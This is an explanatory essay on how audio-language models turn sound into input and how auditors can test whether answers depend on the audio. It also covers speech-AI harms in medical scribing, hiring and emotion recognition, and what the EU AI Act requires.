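# How audio-language models use sound, and what internal explanations offer those who oversee them

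## How sound reaches a language model, and what it means to use it

An audio-language model takes sound as well as text as input and answers in text or speech. Voice assistants use such models, as do tools that summarise calls or answer questions about a recording. Developers usually start with a language model trained only on text, called the text backbone, and add parts that turn sound into something it can process. The same network then processes written instructions, stored documents and recorded speech together, and the answer does not show which of them it is based on.

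Suppose a customer calls a delivery firm and tells its assistant, "I ordered three boxes." The firm's software has put the customer's case notes in the assistant's prompt, and they list five boxes. The assistant replies that five boxes are on the way. The model may have misheard the word, registered the number and then lost it, or followed a sensible rule that written records take precedence over what callers remember. Whoever decides whether to fix the phone line, retrain the model or change nothing needs to know which of these happened, but the reply is the same in each case.

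### From a recording to audio tokens

Qwen3-Omni is a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), software first resamples the recording to 16,000 readings of air pressure a second. It then converts these into a mel-spectrogram, a grid of how much energy falls in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. If the remark lasts four seconds, that makes 64,000 readings and about 400 columns.

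The next stage is the audio encoder, a separate neural network with some 650 million parameters. It shortens the time axis by a factor of eight and combines information from each stretch of sound with information from the stretches around it. It outputs fifty vectors, one for each 80 milliseconds, and the word "three" occupies perhaps four of them. The information those four vectors preserve depends on how the encoder was trained. The Qwen Team trained this one on 20 million hours of audio, with nine tenths of the data for speech recognition and one tenth for a broader understanding of sound, so the training mostly rewarded getting words right.

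An adapter then converts the encoder's vectors into the size and format that the backbone takes as input. The survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) treats encoder, adapter and backbone as the three standard parts of these systems. The adapter is often tiny. In Qwen2-Audio, an older open model that many interpretability studies use, it is a single linear map from 1,280 numbers to 4,096 (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, *Heard but Not Heeded*, 2026). *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) uses a two-layer network.

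Each adapted vector takes up one position in the model's input sequence and is called an audio token. Unlike a text token, an audio token in these models does not correspond to an entry in a fixed vocabulary that anyone can look up. A printout of the customer's fifty audio tokens would therefore not show whether "three" is among them.

Where an investigator should look depends on the model's design. Google's Gemma-4-12B has no audio encoder. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear projection maps each 40 milliseconds of raw waveform straight into the language model, whose own layers must then turn the pressure readings into speech sounds and words. By contrast, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a model with a second encoder for the direction and distance of sounds, and one audio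 token per 160 milliseconds. At that rate, the word "three" would get about two tokens.

### Inside the backbone

The model now has one long sequence made up of the instructions, case notes with the word "five", fifty audio tokens, and any closing text. The backbone processes this sequence in layers, and Qwen2-Audio has 32 of them. At every position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it.

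Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights that add up to one to the positions it can draw on, and brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. Qwen2-Audio has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. For any head, an investigator can add up the weights on audio tokens, as Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) do in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* from the last position of the prompt. A total of 0.3 means that the head takes 30 per cent of its mixture from the audio tokens. It does not show what the mixture contains or what later layers do with it.

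After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. It chooses a token, appends it and repeats the process. *Qwen-Audio* (2023), the paper on an early model of this family, writes the probability of the next token as

$$P_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_{<t},\ \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ all the text before it, and $a$ the audio. Text and sound both stand behind the bar as conditions, and nothing in the expression fixes how much either counts. In practice models often follow the text when the two conflict, a tendency that researchers call text dominance.

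The model computes its answer from the vector at the last position, a point that *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026) builds on. So the spoken "three" can influence the reply only if attention heads carry it to that position from the audio tokens, in one step or several. The written "five" must be carried from the notes in the same way. This description fits most models whose internals researchers have studied so far. It fits Qwen3.8-Omni less well, since that model interleaves its attention layers with recurrent ones that compress earlier input into a summary of fixed size. An inventory of its attention heads would miss any information carried by the recurrent layers.

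Some designers keep the audio out of the text sequence. They insert cross-attention layers between the language model's layers, and text positions use these to draw on audio features. A learned gate usually scales how much gets in. *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) works this way. *PAL* (2025), which compares the two approaches, notes that cross-attention makes the path from audio to text explicit but requires more layers, parameters and computation. The labels in the literature are not fully reliable. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls Qwen2-Audio a cross-attention model, while Glazer and colleagues and Koduru and colleagues describe audio tokens inside the text sequence. An auditor would do well to check the model's code.

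### The cascade, and what a transcript leaves out

The alternative is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model works from the transcript alone. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, offers this option alongside its direct-audio models and recommends it when developers need to be able to inspect each stage, since an application can store the transcript and run policy checks before sending a reply. The transcript would help the delivery firm find the error, because "free boxes" would mean the recogniser had failed, while "three boxes" would mean the text model had received the right word but followed the notes instead.

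The price is whatever the transcript omits, which includes tone of voice, the identity of the speaker and sounds in the background. Billa puts a measure on the loss, the acoustic surplus of a task:

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

Here $A$ is the audio, $T$ the transcript, $Y$ the correct answer, and $I$ mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus is close to zero for the topic of a news item and large for sarcasm. It is also close to zero for the number of boxes, provided the recogniser gets the word right, but larger for whether the customer sounded sure of the number.

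A model with direct access to the audio may still behave like a cascade. Billa paired speech models with cascades that shared their text backbone and compared their answers one by one. On news topics, the speech model Ultravox agreed with its matched cascade at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96 per cent of the time. On emotion in television dialogue, where sound should matter, kappa fell to 0.52, but Ultravox was less accurate than the strongest cascade.

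Evidence conflicts on whether cascades or direct models handle noisy lines better. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Billa's strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, and the direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and common-sense questions. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), which used spoken questions in Korean, Qwen2.5-Omni beat a cascade with nearly the same backbone at every noise level, and by the most in severe noise. The Korean study tested only one direct model, and the two studies differ in language and task, so neither result settles which design the delivery firm should buy.

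The two designs also tend to fail in different ways. In examples from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down" and the cascade chose the wrong action. A direct model could often recover the intent of commands that the recogniser garbled, but when asked for rap music, it chose the right action and wrote "rock" instead of "rap". The same kind of error could change a box count.

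Many direct-audio products also display a transcript, which is easy to misinterpret. According to OpenAI's software documentation, under *Class RealtimeAudioConfig.Input.Transcription*, a separate process produces this text, and developers should treat it as guidance because the model itself takes in the audio. In a support forum thread titled *Gemini Live API*, a developer using Google's equivalent service reported that "My wifi doesn't work" appeared on screen as "My wife isn't well", while the assistant gave a sensible answer about the wifi. One anecdote is little evidence of how often this happens. But if a log reads "three boxes" beside a direct-audio call, those words are a separate recogniser's output, and the assistant may have interpreted the sound differently.

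### Four questions about one answer

With a direct-audio model, then, the reply "five" leaves four questions unanswered: whether the encoder registered the word "three", whether the later layers of the backbone still contained that information, whether it affected the answer, and whether the caller's word was the right evidence to use.

Information about a sound can reach a language model without the model using it in its answers, as work on tone of voice illustrates. Koduru and colleagues took recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, such as happy, sad and whispered, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the style from a model's internal activations. Guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time. Using the late layers of four models' encoders, the probe was right 82 to 85 per cent of the time, so the encoders' activations contained information about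 the style. The probe was still right 78 to 80 per cent of the time throughout Qwen2-Audio's backbone. Yet when the researchers asked Qwen2-Audio to describe the tone, its answers were right 19.7 per cent of the time.

Information about sound can also become harder to detect in later layers. In Gemma-4-12B, Rahul and colleagues could identify individual speech sounds best at layer 11, with a score of 0.65 out of 1, and hardly at all at layer 48, where the score was 0.08. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost useful information. By layer 48 it may represent the word and no longer use the individual sounds, or it may store the sounds in a form too complex for a linear probe to detect. Probes therefore give good evidence that information is present but weak evidence that it is absent.

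Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, add a possibility between registering a sound and using it, in which the model carries a clear internal signal for the wrong category, such as "free" when the speaker said "three". They sort failures into three kinds, none of which is visible from the final answer alone: cues that the model did not perceive, cues that it misinterpreted, and cues that it represented correctly but underused. They diagnosed underuse in seven of the eleven combinations of model and task that they could test cleanly.

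A probe cannot show whether the model should have relied on what the customer said. The customer may be correcting an outdated note, or may have forgotten a second order. The firm may have told the assistant to rely on the record until a member of staff amends it, in which case a model that represented "three" through to its last layer and answered "five" followed its instructions. If the customer had asked what the notes contained, "five" would be correct. Someone has to write down which source should take priority for each kind of request before the internal findings can count for or against the model.

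### Kinds of evidence, and who can obtain them

An investigator has three kinds of evidence: behaviour, stated reasoning and internal states. Behaviour is what the model outputs when the input changes. For example, the investigator can replay the call with "four" in place of "three", or with the notes removed, and check whether the answer changes. Stated reasoning is the explanation a model writes before or with its answer, such as that the caller mentioned three boxes but the record shows five. It can be informative, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and it may not reflect what produced the answer. Internal states are the model's activations and attention weights.

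| Who | Behaviour | Stated reasoning | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Their own conversation | Whatever the product displays | None |
| Firm deploying a vendor's model | Replays, logs, prompts and case notes | Whatever the vendor's interface returns | Normally none |
| Outside auditor with the weights | Any test they can devise; real calls only if the firm shares them | All of it | All of them |
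| Developer | Any test, and often usage records | All of it | All of them, along with the training data |

Auditors describe these positions as black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but grey-box has more than one meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the position of the deploying firm, which has logs and prompts but nothing from inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to internals, including activations. Two auditors could therefore both report grey-box access when only one had examined the model's internals. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes a further category, outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

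Outsiders mostly have to judge the leading commercial models by their behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties can often only send queries, that trials which expose a model's reasoning tend to be short and narrow, and that access to internals is highly limited. Outsiders can evaluate open-weight models without the developer's permission, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes. Billa's study compared the answers of Google's Gemini with those of other models but left it out of the internal analysis, because Billa could reach it only through an interface. Most of what is known about the internals of audio-language models comes from open ones, which may or may not resemble the assistants that answer phone calls.

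### Looking and intervening

Reading a model's internal state shows that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change part of the model or its input and observe the output. Ablation means switching off a component or replacing its output with zeros, its average value, or its value on another input. Researchers can also alter the recording itself, often by replacing the speech with silence of equal length.

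Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another, to test whether that state causes the difference between their outputs. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a small sound classifier. When they ran the classifier on a recording of rain but replaced one early component's output with its output for a vacuum cleaner, the answer switched to vacuum cleaner. In the delivery case, an investigator could run the call once with the customer's words and once with silence, copy states from the first run into the second, and see where the influence of "three" returns. A successful patch shows that a state can change the answer, but it is harder to establish how heavily the model relied on that state in the original call.

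Almost any damage to a network changes its output somewhat, so these tests need a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen components, spread over the layers in the same way. Billa applied this kind of control to directions in the activations. Erasing 159 directions that carry information about the words cut Ultravox's accuracy on news topics from 82.9 per cent to zero, while erasing 159 random directions cut it only to 78.9 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model needs the words. On emotion, the random erasure alone cut accuracy from 40.8 to 18.9 per cent. Without that figure, a researcher who saw a similar fall after erasing, say, the directions for pitch might have concluded that the model was using the speaker's voice.

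## Why overseers of speech systems want internal explanations

When a speech system gets a box count wrong, a delivery firm has to make a second trip. Hospitals, employers and call centres use speech systems whose errors do more harm, and someone there has to decide whether to repair, restrict or withdraw the system. An audit is useful if it informs that decision. How deep it needs to go depends on the harm and the available repairs, as four uses of speech AI illustrate.

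### Medical notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinician's note. Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients in the English public health system, has gathered reports of errors that patients found in their records. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes one case in which a tool recorded that a patient had demyelination, a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, when the scan had found "null demyelination", meaning none. Other tools confused drugs with similar names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions. Brady (2026) writes in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that such mistakes are hard to detect and can lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

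The hospital can correct the patient's record whatever caused the error, but how it prevents the next one depends on the cause. In the demyelination case, the tool worked from a summary of the scan, so the fault may have had nothing to do with sound. If a text model misread an unusual phrase, a better speech recogniser would not help. If a doctor dictated the summary and the recogniser dropped the word "null", the hospital could ask doctors to say "no sign of demyelination" instead. Similarly, with the confused drug names, adding the patient's prescriptions to the prompt might help a model that mishears, but it could worsen the errors of one that already relies on text more than sound.

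An auditor needs the recording to tell these cases apart, but access to recordings is contested. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports on a patient's legal fight to obtain the recording of a telehealth visit. Other patients object to the recording itself. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes a proposed class action that a mother filed against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio on 20 November 2026. She alleges that the hospital recorded her children's visits without her informed consent, and that the vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used data from the visits to improve its products. A hospital that wants to be able to investigate errors therefore has to settle consent and storage before it starts recording.

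### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, sometimes writes text with no basis in the audio. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues tested it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes many speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that can make speech slow and halting. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the recording. In 38 per cent of those cases the invented text was harmful, such as by describing violence or implying a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity, so people who speak haltingly face a greater risk.

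Later studies mostly use recordings without speech, so any text in the transcript counts as invented. In one 2025 test, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of such recordings. The text often consisted of repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report 86.88 per cent for the same model on their own test set in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. The difference probably comes from the choice of sounds and settings, so a rate means little unless the test set is known.

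Newer systems have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on noise files, which should produce no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2 per cent of the files, FunASR for 29.3 per cent, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio for 35.5 per cent.

A hospital that knew about the link between pauses and invented text could cut long silences before transcription, or flag any text time-stamped within them. Related models may behave differently. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) notes that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings, even though it learned from Whisper's transcripts.

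### Whose words the system gets wrong

An employer that scores job interviews from transcripts depends on the recogniser working equally well for every applicant. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested the commercial recognisers of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews from five US cities. They matched Black and white speakers by age and gender and compared word error rates:

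$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in a human transcript. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20 per cent of samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2 per cent of those from white speakers, according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*. Error rates were highest for African American men.

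The researchers also traced the fault without access to the systems' internals. Recognisers of that generation had an acoustic model, which matched sounds to words, and a language model, which judged what word sequences were likely. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. This pointed to the acoustic models and the recordings used to train them, rather than to language models confused by differences in grammar or vocabulary.

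Recognisers have improved since 2020, and those error rates do not describe current products. However, *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that gaps between dialects remain substantial and systematic. In one study of four ethnic varieties of English in the Pacific Northwest, recognisers made the fewest errors on Caucasian American English, followed by African American, Yakama and Chicano English.

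With a cascade, an employer can find garbled answers by comparing transcripts with recordings. A direct-audio model might recognize every word and still give an applicant a lower score for their accent, and a transcript would not show this. The employer would need to know whether the score depends on the words or the voice, and could start by comparing the model's scores for the same answers spoken in different dialects.

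### Emotion in customer calls

Budapest Bank used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices on calls. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that this broke data protection law and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* recounts. Since then the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as voice or face, in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes. The Act's stated reasons include these systems' weak scientific basis and limited reliability.

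Under the ban, whether a system is allowed to infer emotions can depend on the evidence it uses. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the ban covers voice recognition that tracks call-centre employees' anger. Another firm, CMS, lists uses that fall outside the ban, including inferring emotions from written text and tracking customers' emotions by voice. The ban also covers job interviews, because the guidelines count hiring as part of the workplace.

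Suppose a call centre asks a direct-audio model whether an agent was getting frustrated. The model might base its answer on the agent's words, their tone of voice or both. The firm would struggle to show that the model used only the words, which would be easier to show with a cascade. A system meant to analyse only customers may also pick up the agents. In that case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, firms are expected under the guidelines to ensure that they track no employees and have sufficient safeguards. An auditor could test whether the system tracks agents by altering the agent's tone, leaving the customer's side of the call untouched, and seeing whether the scores change.

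The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban on inferring emotions covers a product with a different main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions. Koduru and colleagues used probes to show that many speech models carry information about tone in their activations, but that alone does not mean a product that uses such a model infers anyone's emotions.

### What the law requires

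The AI Act calls a system's developer or seller the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and any emotion recognition that the Act does not ban. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, so the status of a medical scribe may depend on whether it counts as a device that needs outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the dates are as follows.

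| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(f) | No inferring of emotions from biometric data at work or in education, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| 50 | Deployers tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems tell deployers how accurate the system is, what its risks are and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
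| 14 | Human overseers can monitor, interpret, override and stop a high-risk system | Same as Article 13 |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect before December 2027 |

None of these articles requires an explanation of a model's internal workings. The instructions for use under the European Commission's *Article 13* must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also describe, "where applicable", any technical capability the system has to help explain its output. aai-institute's engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques as one way to comply. A provider could also comply through good documentation and test results.

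The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to what an auditor needs. It requires overseers to be able to spot malfunctions, avoid relying too heavily on the output, and interpret it correctly, taking into account the tools available. It does not require anyone to develop a tool that shows whether a note came from the recording if none exists. A hospital could meet much of the requirement by letting clinicians play back the audio for each sentence in a note.

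The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider the effect harmful. It covers decisions based on most Annex III systems. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. On a lenient reading, it might be enough to say, "The software scored your interview and we invited the top ten." BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. If the system had misheard half of a rejected applicant's answers, the applicant could hardly challenge the decision effectively without knowing that.

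Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it applies from the general date of August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk only apply from December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030. On a literal reading of the Act, an interview scorer on sale today could go years without being covered by Article 86.

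Regulators may be able to demand more, because the same regulation allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and related explanations. This power mainly covers products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, which could include a voice assistant whose vendor also trained the model. But the regulation does not explicitly require explanations to come from the model's internals.

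In the United States, lawsuits over medical scribes have centred on consent. Hughes reports in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* that patients sued the two health systems in April 2026 over a scribe made by Abridge, under the federal Wiretap Act and two California privacy laws. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording. But a hospital that gets every patient's consent may still not know why its scribe writes the wrong drug. US regulators have chosen not to class scribes as medical devices, and Digital Trends points out that no central body checks their accuracy before hospitals start using them.

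### Whether outcome tests are enough

The law mostly requires test results and oversight, so a firm might reasonably provide only those. A map of attention heads does not help a patient whose record lists the wrong disease. The 2020 study of racial gaps used only recordings and transcripts, yet it found a serious harm and traced it to one part of the recognisers. Anyone who repairs a model by changing its internals still has to run outcome tests to see whether the repair worked.

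Some problems do not need an internal diagnosis. *Whisper-Aware LLM* describes a system trained to account for how uncertain the sound is, and this system wrote text for only 4.5 per cent of the noise files. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) offers a simpler remedy, in which software searches for the phrases Whisper most often invents and deletes them. This method will miss new inventions, and it could delete a "thank you" that someone actually said.

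Overseers have the strongest reason to look inside a model when one error has several possible causes. Aparin and colleagues found that activations in Whisper's audio encoder distinguish the sounds that lead to invented text, and do so more clearly in deeper layers. This suggests that the encoder already holds information that could help prevent these errors, but that later parts of the model don't use it. The researchers shifted those activations during transcription, a technique called steering, and cut Whisper large-v3's rate of invention from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent, with slightly more errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on speech, from a repair to particular attention heads. These results show that internal findings can lead to effective repairs, although the studies' test conditions differ too much for the figures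 to show which repair is better.

A model can also reach the right answer from the wrong evidence. An emotion detector that relies on words will do well as long as angry callers use angry words, and will fail with a customer who is furious but polite. A good outcome test can expose this by keeping the words the same and changing the tone. But someone has to suspect the problem first, and a model may rely on cues that nobody thought to vary. Inspecting its internals can suggest which cues to test.

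Tests also cover few of the inputs a system will receive, which matters most for rare and serious errors. If Whisper invents text in 1 per cent of clips, a hospital that checks 100 clips has a 37 per cent chance of finding no inventions. If 0.38 per cent of clips contain harmful inventions, the chance of finding none of those is 68 per cent, and the hospital would need to check about 790 clips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that errors occur independently and that the hospital's patients speak like the people in the sample. A detector that reads activations could check every consultation as it happens, though it too can fail on sounds unlike those its developers used.

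Decisions to buy or deploy a system should rest mainly on outcome tests, because they measure the harm directly and any buyer can run them. Internal evidence is worth gathering when the developer has to choose between repairs, when failures are too rare or varied to sample, or when a claim is about which evidence the model used. Researchers still disagree about how much to trust internal explanations, so an overseer who asks for one should also ask what result would prove it wrong.

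### Turning demands into claims

"Show that the model listens" is a poor request to make of a vendor, because almost any demonstration would satisfy it. The claims below are ones that a test could show to be false. Their thresholds are examples, and a hospital should set stricter ones than a delivery firm.

| Demand | Testable claim | Result that would refute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
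| "Show that it listens" | Asked what the caller said, the model changes its answer to match in at least 95 of 100 calls when "four" replaces "three" in the audio | The answer stays the same or follows the case notes in more than five calls | Ability to submit test audio |
| "It must not make things up" | Given 1,000 clips of room tone, music and noise, the system writes text for fewer than ten | Ten or more clips produce text | Ability to submit test audio |
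| "It must work for everyone" | On identical sentences, the word error rate for every dialect group is within two percentage points of the best group's | Any group falls further behind | Ability to submit test audio, with speakers from each group |
| "It can tell how customers feel" | When actors speak the same words calmly and angrily, the emotion label follows the tone | The label stays the same or follows the words | Ability to submit test audio |
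| "It does not monitor our staff" | Changing only the agent's tone leaves every emotion score unchanged | Any score changes by more than it does when the same call runs twice | Test audio and all stored scores |
| "It registered the word but did not use it" | In calls where the model wrongly answers "five", a probe finds "three" in its activations, and strengthening that signal corrects more answers than a matched random control | The random control corrects as many answers | Internal states |
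| "It must give its real reasons" | Removing the evidence that an explanation cites changes the decision more often than removing other evidence of similar length | Both removals change the decision equally often | Stated reasoning and control of the input |

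## Testing from outside whether answers depend on the audio

Anyone who can submit prompts and recordings to a model can test whether its answers depend on the sound. The investigator keeps the question fixed, changes the accompanying audio or text, and compares the answers one by one. A sensible order is to remove the recording, replace it, cut it into fragments, contradict it with text, and finally add irrelevant sound to a question that needs none.

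### Removing the recording

Suppose the delivery firm asks its assistant how many boxes the caller ordered, and gives it the case notes but not the call. If the reply is still "five", the assistant did not need the call to give that answer. Benchmark questions can also be answerable without the audio. For example, one question in MMAU, a benchmark of audio understanding, is about the source of "the moo sound", and a model can choose the cow without any recording.

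Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, measured how common this is. They gave eight open models the questions from MMAU and two similar benchmarks, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, with and without the recordings. Their text-prior rate is the share of a model's full score that it keeps without audio:

$$R_{\mathrm{TP}} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{none}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{full}}}$$

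Qwen2-Audio answered 63.9 per cent of MMAU questions correctly with the recordings and 38.3 per cent without them, so its rate is 38.3/63.9, or 59.9 per cent. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 60.5 per cent on MMAR, 65.1 on MMAU and 72.1 on MMAU-Pro.

These figures overstate how much the wording helps models answer, because guessing also earns points. Chance is 25 per cent on MMAU, so a model with a full score of 63.9 would have a text-prior rate of 39 per cent even if it learned nothing from the wording. Subtracting chance from both of Qwen2-Audio's scores leaves 13.3 points out of 38.9, or 34 per cent. The same correction lowers the averages for the three benchmarks to between 29 and 45 per cent, which is still high for tests that are supposed to require listening.

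Comparing scores with and without audio can change which model appears to make more use of sound. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0 per cent on MMAU, well ahead of Qwen2-Audio, but it scored 60.9 per cent without the recordings. Audio added 14.1 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 25.6 for Qwen2-Audio. Foo and colleagues also tested each model's text backbone on its own. Qwen2-Audio's backbone scored 38.5 per cent, about the same as the finished model without audio. Audio Flamingo 3's backbone scored only 45.5 per cent, compared with 60.9 for the finished model without audio, so training on audio tasks seems to have made the model better at answering such questions from their wording.

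A high text-prior rate mainly indicates a fault in the benchmark. It shows that a model could have answered without the recording, but it may still have used the recording when it had one.

### Why silence is a different test

Some investigators submit a silent recording instead of removing the audio, sometimes because their software expects a sound file. But silence is still an input, and an encoder like Qwen3-Omni's turns it into as many audio tokens as speech of the same length.

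In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) tested whether irrelevant audio affects answers. They gave six open models written questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, none of which needed sound. They then added five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint synthetic noise, or a clip of real-world sound such as music or rainfall. They measured the influence rate, which is the share of questions on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

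Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered 79.15 per cent of the arithmetic questions correctly both without audio and with silence, but adding silence changed 10.16 per cent of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Noise changed 9.63 per cent, so silence was no more neutral than noise. Only 5.7 per cent of answers changed between silence and noise, which suggests that much of the disturbance comes from having any audio input at all. Longer silences disturbed the models more, so the 30 seconds of silence that some researchers have used in place of "no audio" is a particularly poor substitute.

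If silence lowers a model's score, an investigator who uses silence as the baseline will overestimate how much the real recording helped. Foo and colleagues therefore left the audio out altogether, which is the right baseline for testing whether the text is enough. Silence is suited to testing what a phone assistant does when the line is open and the caller says nothing. An audit should state which baseline it used, and preferably report results for both.

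### Changing the sound but not the words

The replacement can also be another recording, such as the same call with "four" in place of "three". To test whether the answer depends on tone or background noise, the investigator changes only that feature and keeps the words the same.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems this way in September 2026, including recent ones from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba. In each of its 183 scenarios, the sound of a call changes which action is right. In one, a medical monitor beeps in the background as a customer agrees to have their electricity disconnected, and the rules for utilities require the agent to put the disconnection on hold.

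A system might get such a case right because of the way the scenario is worded, so Mangla also gave each system the exact transcript as text. A cascade provided a further control. The measure is

$$D = (S_{\text{audio}} - S_{\text{transcript}}) - (C_{\text{audio}} - C_{\text{transcript}})$$

where $S$ is the system's score for choosing the right action and $C$ is the cascade's. The first bracket is what the system gains from the sound. The second removes any difference that comes merely from transcription, such as a drug name that the recogniser misses.

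Of the 23 systems that could take the test in both forms, 11 gained significantly more from the audio than the cascade did. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni gained 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Google's gemini-3.7-flash gained 0.23. Gemini 3.8 Live gained 0.07 and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 gained 0.05, but neither gain was significant after correcting for the number of systems. Only one of the seven live-conversation products among the 23 passed. Newer releases did not reliably do better than older ones in the same family.

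A system can pass without responding to the sound in the right way. Mistral's Voxtral Small passed largely because it took some action on 65 per cent of the audio calls but on only 37 per cent of the transcripts. Mangla therefore also counted the scenarios in which a system chose correctly for both versions of a call. Voxtral Small did so in 2 per cent of scenarios, and the best system, gemini-3.7-flash, did so in 35 per cent. Nearly all the scored clips used one synthetic voice, so the results may not apply to real callers.

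### Cutting the recording into fragments

A model may depend on the audio but need very little of it. To measure this, Foo and colleagues cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and asked the same question about each piece separately. The retention rate is the average accuracy on the pieces as a share of accuracy on the whole recording:

$$R_N = \frac{\text{average accuracy on the } N \text{ pieces}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{full}}}$$

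On MMAU's speech questions, accuracy fell from 67.2 per cent with the full recording to 57.5 per cent with half of it, a retention rate of 86 per cent. On music questions it fell from 65.9 to 64.6 per cent, a rate of 98 per cent. Half a song is usually enough to identify an instrument, while the answer to a question about a conversation may be in the half that was removed.

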